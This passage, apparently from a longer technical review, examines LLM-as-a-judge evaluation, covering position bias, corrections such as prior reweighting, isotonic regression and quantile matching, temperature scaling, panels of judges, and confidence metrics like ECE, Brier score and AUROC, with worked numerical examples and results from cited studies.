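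Position bias persists in decision models such as Jev and d1. All eight models tested were biased by position, with differences of up to 24 in 100, even though the prompt told them to ignore the order. Averaging over both orders changed their accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 points, so a clearly measurable bias can have little effect on accuracy.

Less standard tasks still produce large order effects:

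- *LLMAdBench* (2026) had eight judges compare chatbot responses that contain advertising. Swapping the responses led to inconsistent verdicts in 31.4% of cases on average, and in 24.4% for the most stable judge.
- *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini picked the same slot in both orders on 78.7% of the pairs in one dataset of long texts. That limits its accuracy there to 60.7%.
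- In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026), the accuracy of general-purpose models fell by 8 to 24 points when they had to be right in both orders. Models fine-tuned as judges lost 10 to 45 points. Random guessing would produce a drop of 25 points, from 50% to 25%, so part of the loss may come from indecision.

A model's preference for one position can also vary widely between tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 was within 0.041 of an even split on MT-Bench. On SummEval, its position term of −2.35 in *BayesJudge* implies that it would choose the second of two equally good summaries 91% of the time. Its verdict depended on the order for 908 pairs, and it picked the summary shown second both times on 794 of them and the one shown first both times on only one. A weak preference on a public benchmark is therefore weak evidence about a new task. Judging a sample of the new task's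 pairs in both orders measures the preference directly, without any human labels.

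## Does correcting the score distribution help when judges rate on a scale?

A pairwise judge that sees texts in random order should pick A about half the time. Ratings have no such target, because people don't use every point on a scale equally often. In *Aligning with Human Judgement*, Liu and colleagues report that 86.7% of SummEval's summaries have a human consistency score of 5. A judge that used all five scores equally often could match the human score on at most 33.3% of these summaries (the 20% it scored 5, plus the 13.3% that people scored lower). Its average score of 3 would also be at least 1.47 points below the human average.

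The distribution of human scores is a better target. Matching it can bring a judge's scores to roughly the right level, but it improves the ranking much less.

### Likelihood times prior

Bayes' rule splits the judge's probability of giving score s to text y into two parts (∝ means "is proportional to"):

```
judge p(s | y)  ∝  judge p(y | s)  ×  judge p(s)
                    likelihood         prior
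```

The prior is the judge's general tendency to use each score. The likelihood describes the texts that the judge expects to find at each score, which Liu and colleagues interpret as its evaluation standard. Human ratings split in the same way. If people and the judge have the same likelihood, we can replace the judge's prior with the human one:

```
human p(s | y)  ∝  judge p(s | y)  ×  human p(s) / judge p(s)
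```

If the judge gives a score to 40% of texts and people give it to 20%, the rule therefore halves that score's probability on every text, before renormalising. When the human prior is uniform, the rule reduces to dividing by the judge's prior, as in the calibration methods described earlier. Averaging the judge's score probabilities over many texts gives its prior. Estimating the human prior requires only the overall distribution of human scores.

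In a 2024 paper, Liu and colleagues tried this correction on coherence ratings. The mean absolute error (the average distance between the judge's scores and the human ones) fell from 1.62 to 1.16 on HANNA but rose from 0.78 to 0.86 on SummEval. They concluded that the judge and people have different evaluation standards and that the prior isn't the main problem, so they switched to pairwise comparisons, where they expected the standards to be closer. The paper's judges ranged from Mistral 7B to GPT-4 Turbo.

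### Does the remaining error show a difference in standards?

One pass of reweighting doesn't generally make the two score distributions equal, even when the standards are identical. Some of the remaining error may therefore come from a leftover difference in priors, rather than all of it coming from the likelihood, as the argument requires.

In a hypothetical example, a judge rates texts on a two-point scale, and each text looks either clean or flawed. A text looks clean 90% of the time if it deserves a high score and 10% of the time if it deserves a low one. People and the judge agree on these rates. They differ only on the share of texts that deserve a high score, which people know is 90% and the judge expects to be 50%. Overall, 82% of the texts therefore look clean.

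| Probability of a high score | Clean text | Flawed text | Average over all texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.988 | 0.500 | 0.900 |
| Judge, uncorrected | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.756 |
| Judge, after one pass | 0.963 | 0.244 | 0.834 |
| Judge, after a second pass | 0.979 | 0.367 | 0.869 |
| Judge, weights that match the average exactly | 0.988 | 0.500 | 0.900 |

The judge's real prior is 0.5, but its average over these texts is 0.756 because most of them look clean. The correction uses the average, so it underestimates how far the judge's prior is from the human one. Someone who stopped after one pass could wrongly attribute the remaining gap to the judge's standards.

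The approximation is well understood. Liusie, Manakul and Gales (2023), in *Mitigating Word Bias in Zero-shot Prompt-based Classifiers*, show that one-pass weights replace the average of a ratio with a ratio of averages. Weights that match a target distribution exactly do exist, but finding them takes a search. They ran that search, with equal shares as the target, on six classification datasets using FlanT5-large, a small instruction-tuned model. It was 1.0 to 3.7 points more accurate than a correction based on an empty input. (The two methods also differ in whether they use real texts, so the one-pass approximation may not explain the whole difference.)

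Mean absolute error is also a poor test of whether a judge's score distribution matches the human one. Suppose people use the scores 1 to 5 equally often and a judge gives every text a 3. Its mean absolute error is 1.2. If the judge instead drew its scores at random from the human distribution, the error would rise to 1.6. Spreading out a judge's scores can therefore increase the error when those scores carry little information about quality, which may have happened on SummEval.

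Some of the error also comes from the human ratings. If a rater gives a text its true score 60% of the time and is one point too high or too low 20% of the time each, even a judge that always gives the true score has a mean absolute error of 0.4. Liu and colleagues don't estimate this noise, so we can't tell how much of the remaining 1.16 and 0.86 it explains. Estimating it would require several ratings of the same text. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), for example, the judge disagreed with a human rater on individual items about as much as the rater disagreed with their own earlier ratings, though this was one person rating 20 pairs.

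The standards may well differ, but the test doesn't isolate that difference from an incomplete correction and noisy ratings.

### Why the ranking often stays the same

Reweighting multiplies each score's probability by a factor that is the same for every text, then renormalises. If the ratio of text B's probability to text A's never falls as the score rises, the two distributions are ordered by likelihood ratio, and reweighting preserves the order of the texts. The factors cancel in the ratio, and renormalising only multiplies it by a constant. The ratio therefore still never falls after the correction, so B's expected score is still at least as high as A's.

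In this example, the judge gives scores of 1, 2 and 3 to 40%, 40% and 20% of a large set of texts, and people give them to 20%, 40% and 40%, so the factors are 0.5, 1 and 2.

| Text | Judge's probabilities for 1, 2, 3 | Expected score before | Probabilities after | Expected score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 1.70 | 0.26, 0.32, 0.42 | 2.16 |
| Text 2 | 0.20, 0.30, 0.50 | 2.30 | 0.07, 0.21, 0.71 | 2.64 |
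| Text 3 | 0.45, 0.10, 0.45 | 2.00 | 0.18, 0.08, 0.73 | 2.55 |
| Text 4 | 0.05, 0.80, 0.15 | 2.10 | 0.02, 0.71, 0.27 | 2.24 |

The ratios of text 2 to text 1 are 0.4, 1 and 2.5, so text 2 must still score higher. Both scores rise by about 0.4, which would matter if a text needed a score of 2 to pass.

Texts 3 and 4 do change places. The judge splits most of its probability between 1 and 3 for text 3 but puts most of it on 2 for text 4, so their distributions aren't ordered in this way. Reweighting can therefore change a Spearman correlation, as it did in Asato and colleagues' experiments with small judges. It has little effect when most texts' score distributions have a single peak and differ only in where that peak falls on the scale.

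### Right order, wrong level

Ranking systems requires only the order of the scores, but the share of answers that are good enough depends on their level. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) gives an example with a nine-point scale on which 7 or higher is acceptable. A worker rates five case summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and a judge rates them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Both rank the summaries in the same order, but three are acceptable by the worker's scores and none by the judge's.

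They found the same problem in 33 judge configurations built on models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4-mini. Each configuration scored AI responses to workplace tasks, and workers with experience in the occupation rated the same responses. On pairs that the workers had rated differently, 25 of the configurations matched the workers' order at least 60% of the time, counting ties as half a match. But the share of responses rated acceptable ranged from 3.0% to 97.9% across configurations, compared with 61.1% for the workers. Claude Opus 4.7 was the strictest, with scores averaging 3.23 points below the workers'.

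Random errors in individual human ratings are unlikely to explain differences this large, because they tend to cancel in an average. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports that, on one set of school essays, pairs of trained human raters differed in average strictness by 0.7% to 1.0% of the score range, while the LLM judges differed from one another by 15% to 33%.

Adding a constant to every score isn't enough to correct the level. On a second set of essays, scored from 0 to 1,000, the judges in *LLM Judges as Raters* averaged 62 points above the human score for the weakest fifth and 216 points below it for the strongest. Judges can also exaggerate differences in quality. The judge in *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* ranked programs much as the human rater did (a correlation of 0.77), but the quality gap between raw and refined code was 2.8 times as large in its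 scores as in the human's.

### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression can correct both compressed and stretched scales. It maps judge scores to human ratings using the non-decreasing curve with the smallest squared error. If humans give an average rating of 5.8 to responses the judge scored 3, and 6.4 to those it scored 4, then 3 becomes 5.8 and 4 becomes 6.4. If the averages are in the wrong order, the method gives both scores the same value. Unlike reweighting by priors, it needs a human rating for each judged response in the fitting set.

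Lyu and Thompson fitted the curve on some tasks and tested it on others. The correction reduced average bias to at most 0.003 points in each of the 32 configurations with nearly complete results. But the corrected scores explained at most 8.5% of the variance in individual worker ratings (cross-validated R-squared of 0.085). For the best configuration, the remaining errors had a standard deviation of 1.85 points, barely less than the 1.94 of the ratings themselves.

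The 8.5% understates how good the judges are, because each response had only one rating and no judge can predict a rater's random errors. If half the variance were noise, a perfect judge would explain 50%, and 8.5% would be about a sixth of that. Still, the judges' information seems limited. A simple regression on the words in each response, trained on 36,649 worker ratings, ordered 64.3% of the pairs correctly, compared with 65.8% for the best of the 32 judges.

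Correcting the average rating doesn't necessarily correct the acceptance rate. These are the errors across the same 32 configurations, in percentage points:

| How the acceptance rate was estimated | Median error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Share of raw scores of 7 or higher | 24.0 | 58.1 |
| Share of isotonic-corrected scores of 7 or higher | 10.7 | 39.6 |
| Average acceptance probability, fitted directly | 0.0 | 0.1 |
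| The acceptance rate in the fitting data, with no judge | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Isotonic regression predicts average ratings, which vary less than individual ratings. When the average rating is near the cutoff, as it is here, this can move many responses to the wrong side of the cutoff. Fitting the probability of acceptance avoids this problem. However, ignoring the judge and reusing the acceptance rate from the labelled data also avoids it, so an accurate overall rate doesn't show that the judge can tell good responses from bad ones.

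### Quantile matching

Quantile matching gives each judge score the human score at the same position in the distribution. If a judge gives 60% of texts a 3 or lower, and 60% of human scores are 4 or lower, then a 3 becomes a 4. With F for the share of scores at or below a given value, the rule is:

corrected score = inverse of F for people, applied to F for the judge (score)

Quantile matching can correct some differences in standards that reweighting can't. Suppose a strict judge puts all its probability on a 3 for texts that people consistently give a 4. In the terms used above, the judge and the people have different likelihoods. Reweighting has no effect because the judge gave 4 a probability of zero, but quantile matching changes the 3 to a 4. A simple correction of the scores may therefore help even if Liu and colleagues are right about standards.

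The formula needs only the two distributions, so the human scores don't have to be for the same texts. Liu and colleagues propose using it to turn a ranking from pairwise comparisons into scores. If people give 10% of texts a 1 and 20% a 2, the bottom 10% of the ranking get a 1 and the next 20% get a 2. The human distribution can be a guess or come from a sample.

Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, tested a version of quantile matching that updates the two distributions after each new labelled example. They compared it with other corrections on five datasets with five-point scales, using GPT-5, Kimi K3 and two smaller models as judges. Quantile matching reduced the median absolute error across judges and datasets from about 0.77 to 0.53 points, and isotonic regression reduced it to 0.57. The two methods differed more in their effect on the shape of the score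 distribution. Quantile matching reduced the distance from the human distribution by 28%, while isotonic regression increased it by 9%, probably because it predicts averages, which bunch together.

The median Spearman correlation with human scores was 0.494 both before and after correction. Quantile matching and isotonic regression can merge scores but never reverse their order, so they were unlikely to change the correlation much. The fall in absolute error therefore came almost entirely from correcting the overall level of the scores.

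The correction requires a modest amount of labelled data. Subasic and colleagues found that stopping after 200 labelled examples left the median error 5% to 6% above the best point in the same run, compared with about 9% after 100. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found that a simpler correction, which only shifts and stretches the scale, was unreliable with fewer than about 40 labelled examples. More labels don't help if raters can't agree on what they are rating, in which case *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) recommends improving the human rubric.

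None of the corrections worked well on BiGGen Bench, where every item has its own scoring rubric. A judge may be too strict under one rubric and too lenient under another, and a single curve can't correct both.

### Corrections that differ between groups

A correction that depends on more than the judge's score can also change the ranking. Suppose a judge adds a point to every long answer. It gives 4 to a short answer that people rate 4, and 4.5 to a long one that they rate 3.5. Applying an increasing function to the scores can't put the short answer ahead, but subtracting a point from every long answer does.

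*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) applies this idea to pairwise judging. Its method, CaLLM, starts with the judge's stated confidence that the first answer is better and looks for groups of comparisons in which that confidence is systematically higher or lower than how often humans prefer that answer. The groups can be known in advance, such as pairs in which one answer is much longer, or found in numerical representations of the answers. CaLLM then adjusts the confidence until the error is small in every group it can identify.

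With Muse-Glimmer-30B as the judge, CaLLM raised accuracy by about 4.6 percentage points on average across five datasets. On PKU, a collection of comparisons on safety-related prompts, accuracy rose from 63% to 69%. CaLLM was also better calibrated within groups than corrections that used the same labels to fit a single curve for all pairs. It needs enough comparisons labeled with human preferences in each group to learn from. The datasets ranged from 709 to 73,900 comparisons, and the gains tended to be largest on the large ones.

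These results don't show that the method would work on rating scales, which the paper leaves to future work. A simpler kind of group-wise correction already exists for ratings. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) corrects a judge's predictions of each user's satisfaction one scenario at a time, using the scores that the user gave in other scenarios. It either shifts the predictions to the average of those scores or maps them onto the scores' distribution. This requires earlier ratings from every user. It preserves the order of one user's predictions within a scenario, apart from ties, but can change the order between scenarios and between users.

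*Human-Residual Steering* (2026) instead learns a correction that varies from item to item. It trains on individual human ratings and changes the judge's internal representations, so it can't be used with a model available only through a text interface.

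## Does overconfidence lower agreement with humans?

When a single LLM judge chooses between two labels, overconfidence by itself can't change the verdict, so it can't lower the judge's agreement with humans. It matters once someone averages the judge's probabilities with others or compares them with a fixed cutoff. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) argues that overconfidence limits judges' reliability, and Zhou and colleagues cite Ma and colleagues for the argument that it makes a model unfair, which would lower its agreement with people.

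### Changing confidence without changing verdicts

Temperature scaling divides all of a judge's log-odds by the same positive number, the temperature. A temperature above 1 makes the judge less confident, and one below 1 makes it more confident. Take the earlier judge that gives its chosen label a probability of 0.9 on each of 100 pairs and is right on 70 of them:

| Temperature | Probability of the chosen label | Overconfidence (points) | Entropy-based confidence | Accuracy, most likely label | Accuracy, randomly drawn label |
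|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 29 | −0.07 | 70% | 70% |
| 1 | 0.90 | 20 | −0.33 | 70% | 66% |
| 2.59 | 0.70 | 0 | −0.61 | 70% | 58% |
| 5 | 0.61 | −9 | −0.67 | 70% | 54% |

A temperature of 2.59 removes the overconfidence, but the judge still gets the same 30 pairs wrong. Dividing the log-odds by a positive number never changes their sign, so every verdict stays the same.

The temperature divides the shift along with the evidence:

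log-odds / T = (scale / T) × signal + shift / T

The shift therefore keeps its size relative to the evidence. Even if a judge is much more overconfident on some pairs than on others, its verdicts stay the same as long as no log-odds value changes sign.

Two studies applied this correction to models that make yes-or-no decisions. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested LLMs as content moderators. Every fitted temperature was above 1, which indicates overconfidence. Applying the temperatures improved calibration but left the rates of misses and false alarms unchanged. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) rescaled the saved outputs of models that had judged whether one thing directly causes another. Higher temperatures reduced Gemma-31B's calibration error and made less difference to Qwen2.5-72B's, but neither model's answers changed. The arithmetic guarantees that the answers stay the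 same, but the studies show that real models can be clearly overconfident in a way that doesn't affect their decisions.

More flexible corrections can change a ranking, but they don't reliably improve it. Of the 17 methods Subasic and colleagues tested, 14 significantly improved on the judge's raw scores, but even those able to reorder items left the median rank correlation unchanged. In *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), calibrating judges' scores raised the Kendall correlation with human scores from 0.67 to 0.69 on one task and lowered it from 0.49 to 0.46 on another. Gemini 2.5 Flash's correlation on one dataset fell from 0.62 to 0.54 after the correction turned many of its 5s into 4s.

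The last column of the table covers a judge that draws its answer at random from its probabilities, as chatbots normally do. Contrary to the complaint, overconfidence makes this judge more accurate. The judge is right more often than not, so drawing a less likely label usually hurts accuracy, and overconfidence makes such draws rarer. The effect may be small in practice. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reran Llama and Gemini judges at sampling temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0 and found that agreement with people hardly changed.

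### Panels of judges

A panel that averages its members' probabilities does depend on their scale. Suppose one judge gives A a probability of 0.99 and two others give it 0.30. A majority vote returns B, but the average is 0.53, so the panel returns A:

| Temperature applied | Judge 1 | Judges 2 and 3 | Average | Panel's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.53 | A |
| 3, to judge 1 only | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.47 | B |
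| 3, to all judges | 0.82 | 0.43 | 0.56 | A |
| 0.5, to all judges | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.44 | B |

The verdict changes to B if only the first judge becomes less confident, but not if all three do. It also changes to B if all three become more confident, because averaging probabilities close to 0 and 1 is almost the same as counting votes. An overconfident judge therefore gains undue influence mainly when the others are less overconfident.

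Some panels average log-odds instead (log pooling). Applying the same temperature to all the judges then doesn't change a two-label verdict, but a single extreme judge has more influence than under ordinary averaging. If four judges give a label a probability of 0.30, a fifth can't change the verdict by ordinary averaging even with a probability of 1, because the average would be only 0.44. With log pooling, any probability above 0.967 changes it. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) derives the general condition that, when all judges have equal weight, the outlier determines the verdict if its log-odds exceed the sum of the log-odds against it.

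In one experiment, six small judges rated translations from 1 to 5. Log pooling with equal weights had a Spearman correlation of only 0.002 with human ratings, compared with 0.141 for the best single judge. Keeping just two of the judges raised the pooled correlation to 0.147. The paper attributes the poor result to a weak judge, Qwen2.5-7B. But a judge can lower the pooled correlation by being wrong too often as well as by being too sure, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

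*JudgeMoE* also comes close to varying confidence alone. Its method learns how much weight to give each judge on each item, then applies a temperature to the pooled distribution. Temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3 gave average correlations of 0.383, 0.383 and 0.373 across ten combinations of dataset and rating scale.

Ignoring confidence discards useful information. In *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026) combined nine small models that answered questions rather than judging texts. Using each model's full distribution over answers, instead of only its top answer, improved on majority voting by 8.4 percentage points. Weighting the models by their estimated reliability added another 5.5 points.

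If human labels are available, a panel can weight judges by their track record instead. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) gives each verdict a weight of

log((correct verdicts + 1) / (wrong verdicts + 1))

A judge that was right on 16 of 20 labelled items gets a weight of 1.22, and one that was right on 12 gets 0.37. The first judge would outvote two judges with the lower weight, however confident any of them were.

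### Probability-weighted scores

On a rating scale, the most likely score doesn't depend on temperature, but the probability-weighted average used in G-EVAL does. These three texts show two different effects:

| Text | Probabilities of 3, 4, 5 | Most likely score | Weighted score | Weighted score at temperature 0.25 | Weighted score at temperature 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | 0.10, 0.60, 0.30 | 4 | 4.20 | 4.06 | 4.001 |
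| Text 2 | 0.30, 0.60, 0.10 | 4 | 3.80 | 3.94 | 3.999 |
| Text 3 | 0.50, 0.05, 0.45 | 3 | 3.95 | 3.79 | 3.517 |

As confidence rises, texts 1 and 2 both approach a score of 4. Their exact scores still differ, but rounding to two decimals makes them tie. Text 3 drops from second place to third because the judge is split between 3 and 5, and higher confidence shifts probability towards 3, which is slightly more likely. Temperature can therefore change how well weighted scores correlate with human scores (Spearman), but not how well the most likely scores do.

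Two papers from 2024, by Zhou and colleagues and Liu and colleagues, compare direct scoring with G-EVAL on News Room and SummEval. These are average Spearman correlations over eight criteria:

| Judge | Direct scoring (top score) | G-EVAL (weighted score) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.51 | 0.52 |

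Weighting improved Mistral's results on seven of the eight criteria and worsened Llama-3's on all eight. (The published average for Llama-3 is 0.33, but the eight correlations behind it average 0.31.) G-EVAL also uses a different prompt, with an instruction to reason about the criterion, so the weighting may not have caused all of these differences.

In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) compared the two kinds of score more cleanly by computing both from the same prompts. They tested GPT-4o and three judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters on RewardBench and MT-Bench. The weighted average was more accurate than the most likely answer in 92 of 120 cases.

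Ties explain most of the advantage of weighted averages over most likely scores. When judges rated each answer from 1 to 9 without giving an explanation, the two answers' most likely scores were tied on 17% of GPT-4o's RewardBench pairs and 35% of Llama-3.1-8B's. A tie counts as half right, but the weighted average was higher for the better answer on 72% of GPT-4o's tied pairs and 69% of Llama-3.1-8B's. Breaking ties should therefore account for about 3.7 of the 4.0 points of accuracy that GPT-4o gained, and about 6.7 of Llama-3.1-8B's 7.1.

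They also found that asking a judge to write an explanation before scoring makes it more confident. The explanation cut the standard deviation of GPT-4o's score distributions from 0.103 to 0.039, on a scale from 0 to 1. Dropping it raised accuracy on RewardBench by an average of 6.5 points for weighted scores, but only 1.4 for the most likely scores. An explanation can also change the verdict, so this experiment doesn't vary confidence alone. Still, the larger gain for weighted scores suggests that much of the harm comes from losing the small differences they depend on.

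### Order averaging

Order averaging cancels a constant shift, as the earlier example showed, and it does so at any scale. With σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), the function that turns log-odds into a probability, the judge's two probabilities for the first text are:

```
First text in slot A:  σ(scale × signal + shift)
First text in slot B:  σ(scale × signal − shift)
```

If the signal is zero, the two probabilities add up to 1, because σ(shift) + σ(−shift) = 1. A positive signal raises both and a negative signal lowers both, so the sign of the signal determines whether their average is above or below 0.5, however confident the judge is.

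The margin can become too small to survive rounding, however. This is the earlier close call, with a signal of 0.5 and a shift of −0.8, and with all log-odds multiplied by the same number:

| Log-odds multiplied by | First text in slot A | First text in slot B | Exact average | Average after rounding to two decimals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.426 | 0.786 | 0.606 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.047 | 1.000 | 0.524 | 0.53 |
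| 20 | 0.002 | 1.000 | 0.501 | 0.50 (tie) |

Truncated output has the same effect. Some interfaces return probabilities only for the five most likely tokens. If "A" is on that list in both orders and "B" is on it in neither, software that treats the missing probability as zero gives each text a score of 1 in one order and 0 in the other, so the texts tie. Averaging log-odds instead of probabilities avoids the rounding problem but can't recover a missing token's probability.

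Liu and colleagues measured the benefit of order averaging for three judges that ranked texts by coherence. The table gives Spearman correlations with human scores, multiplied by 100 and averaged over ten runs:

| Judge | News Room before | News Room after | SummEval before | SummEval after | HANNA before | HANNA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 55.6 | 57.7 | 25.6 | 32.9 | 33.0 | 34.2 |
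| Llama-2 7B | 38.9 | 40.5 | 15.6 | 16.2 | 29.2 | 31.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 54.2 | 56.7 | 36.8 | 38.5 | 37.6 | 37.8 |

They attribute GPT-3.5's modest gains to its heavily skewed probabilities, arguing that an overconfident model is hard to correct. They read these probabilities from the five most likely tokens, so truncation could have contributed.

The rest of the table doesn't support this explanation well. Llama-2's probabilities mostly fell between 0.3 and 0.7, yet its average gain over the three datasets was the same as GPT-3.5's, about 1.5 points. On News Room, GPT-3.5 gained the most of the three judges. The gains may instead differ because some judges had stronger position preferences than others, and a judge with a weak preference has little to gain.

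Wang, Zhang and Choi show that discarding a judge's confidence before combining the two orders can lower accuracy. They had Llama-3.1-8B write an explanation and then choose the first answer, the second or a tie. Taking the most likely verdict in each order and then combining the two gave 56.7% accuracy on RewardBench, while averaging the probabilities first and then taking the most likely verdict gave 73.1%. The two procedures can differ only when the orders disagree. The whole gain therefore comes from pairs on which the judge was surer in one order than in the other, and a judge with probabilities of 0 and 1 in both orders would have gained nothing.

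### Fixed cutoffs

Scale also matters when a system acts only on verdicts above a certain confidence. A probability of 0.88 fails a cutoff of 0.9, but doubling the log-odds raises it to 0.98. To save work, the ranking method in *Aligning with Human Judgement* explores only the likelier outcome of a comparison when confidence is above a cutoff, and both outcomes otherwise. Overconfidence therefore leaves fewer chances to correct a mistake. Liu and colleagues expect the best cutoff to differ between models for this reason.

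*Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (Wang, Deng and Yang, 2026) gives an example in which filtering by confidence moved an estimate further from the human result. GPT-5-nano rated about 4,000 sentences from the minutes of the US Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee by how strongly they favoured tighter policy. The researchers then estimated how the committee's stance was related to changes in consumer prices. The slope was 0.086 with human labels and 0.048 with GPT-5-nano's. Keeping only the sentences on which the model reported a confidence above 90 reduced the slope to 0.026. However, the human estimate used all the sentences, so some of this drop may come from the selection of sentences. Applying the same filter to the human labels would show how much.

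### Calibration and alignment in social science

The same paper compares calibration with human agreement on a larger scale. Eight models rated texts from nine datasets on 14 qualities, such as politeness, formality and offensiveness. The researchers rescaled the scores to 0–100 and counted a rating as correct if it was within a fixed distance of the human score, for example 10 points. They measured calibration error as the expected calibration error introduced earlier, with each band weighted by its size, and alignment as the Spearman correlation between model and human scores.

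Qwen2.5-7B had the lowest calibration error, 0.180, but an alignment of only 0.427. GPT-5-mini had the highest alignment, 0.605, but a much larger calibration error of 0.466. Wang, Deng and Yang call this an alignment-calibration gap and conclude that how well a model measures something is a poor guide to whether its confidence is trustworthy.

The two figures come from different confidence measures, however. For Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers used the probabilities of the tokens in its score. For GPT-5-mini, they asked the model how confident it was. They report several measures for the smaller models:

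| Model | How confidence was measured | Calibration error | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | token probabilities of the score | 0.180 | 0.427 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | stated by the model | 0.459 | 0.418 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | probability of "True" when asked if the score is correct | 0.597 | 0.427 |
| Gemma-2-9B | token probabilities of the score | 0.212 | 0.425 |
| Gemma-2-9B | stated by the model | 0.478 | 0.424 |
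| GPT-5-mini | stated by the model | 0.466 | 0.605 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | stated by the model | 0.516 | 0.587 |
| GPT-5-nano | stated by the model | 0.342 | 0.501 |

Qwen2.5-7B's calibration error more than triples from one measure to another, while its alignment barely changes. Its stated confidence is about as badly calibrated as GPT-5-mini's. Across all eight models, the rank correlation between the calibration error of stated confidence and alignment is only about 0.12. The data therefore show only that calibration and agreement with people can vary separately, not that better-calibrated models agree less with people.

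A low calibration error can also be uninformative. Fitting a curve to labelled examples often reduced the error from above 0.4 to below 0.03, but mostly by moving every confidence value towards the model's overall rate of correct ratings. If confidence is nearly the same on every item, as with the earlier judge that returned 0.7 for every pair, it can't separate correct ratings from incorrect ones.

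### Confidence as a sign of competence

A judge can also be confident because it has strong evidence. The six pairs used earlier to compare the metrics, with signals of ±0.1, ±0.5 and ±1, show three ways in which confidence can rise:

| Judge | Scale | Shift | Entropy-based confidence | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 0.8 | −0.59 | 4 of 6 |
| Stronger evidence | 4 | 0.8 | −0.36 | 5 of 6 |
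| Lower temperature | 4 | 3.2 | −0.26 | 4 of 6 |
| Stronger lean towards A | 1 | 3 | −0.21 | 3 of 6 |

All three changes make the judge more confident, but the first raises its accuracy, the second leaves it unchanged and the third lowers it. The correlation between confidence and agreement can therefore be positive, zero or negative, depending on what varies among the judges or prompts compared. A mixture of these cases could explain why Zhou and colleagues found only weak correlations for the confidence metrics.

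Sometimes the more overconfident judge agrees better with humans. Before order averaging, GPT-3.5 had the most skewed probabilities of the three judges in *Aligning with Human Judgement* and the highest correlations with human judgements on SummEval and HANNA. In *Generalised Probabilistic Modelling and Improved Uncertainty Estimation in Comparative LLM-as-a-judge*, Fathullah and Gales (2025) compared two 3-billion-parameter judges on SummEval. Qwen2.5's rankings had an average correlation of 0.46 with human rankings, against 0.42 for the older Flan-T5. But Qwen2.5's uncertainty was a poorer guide to which of its rankings were good, which Fathullah and Gales attribute partly to the overconfidence of modern language models.

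## Which confidence signals predict that a judge's verdict is wrong?

The four label-free metrics describe a judge or a prompt over a whole dataset. A user who has 10,000 verdicts and time to check 500 needs a score for each verdict that is low when the judge is likely to be wrong. The probability of the verdict token works moderately well for some judges that answer immediately, but it is often no better than chance for judges that write out their reasoning first. Averaging over varied prompts and training classifiers on labelled mistakes usually work better, but all of these methods leave many errors among the confident verdicts.

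### Calibration error, Brier score and AUROC

Expected calibration error (ECE), mentioned earlier, usually uses ten bands of equal width:

```
ECE = sum over bands of  (share of verdicts in the band) × | accuracy in the band − mean confidence in the band |
```

The Brier score is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both measures.

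AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. At 1, confidence separates correct verdicts from wrong ones perfectly, and at 0.5, it does no better than chance. Below 0.5, the judge tends to be more confident when it is wrong.

These three judges are all right on 70 of 100 verdicts:

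| Confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 on every verdict | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 on 50 verdicts (45 right), 0.5 on the other 50 (25 right) | 0 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| 0.99 on the 70 right verdicts, 0.98 on the 30 wrong ones | 0.29 | 0.29 | 1.00 |

If a judge reports the same confidence for every verdict, that confidence can be perfectly calibrated but is useless for choosing which verdicts to check. The judge with confidences of 0.98 and 0.99 is badly overconfident, yet checking its 30 least confident verdicts would catch every mistake.

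Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* that passing all the confidences through a strictly increasing function leaves AUROC unchanged. Temperature scaling is such a function. It can bring a judge's confidence closer to its actual accuracy, but someone who checks the 500 least confident verdicts would check the same 500 as before.

### Overconfidence on a hard benchmark

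*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* measured the confidence of 14 models on 350 answer pairs from JudgeBench. It used three methods, the last of them only on models that expose token probabilities:

- Stated confidence: the model gives a number from 0 to 100 along with its verdict.
- Repeated sampling: the model judges the pair ten times at a temperature of 0.7, and the share of runs that return the most common verdict is the confidence.
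- Token probability: the confidence is the renormalised probability of the chosen label.

GPT-4o's calibration error was 39, 47 and 45 percentage points respectively, so the problem doesn't depend on how one extracts the confidence.

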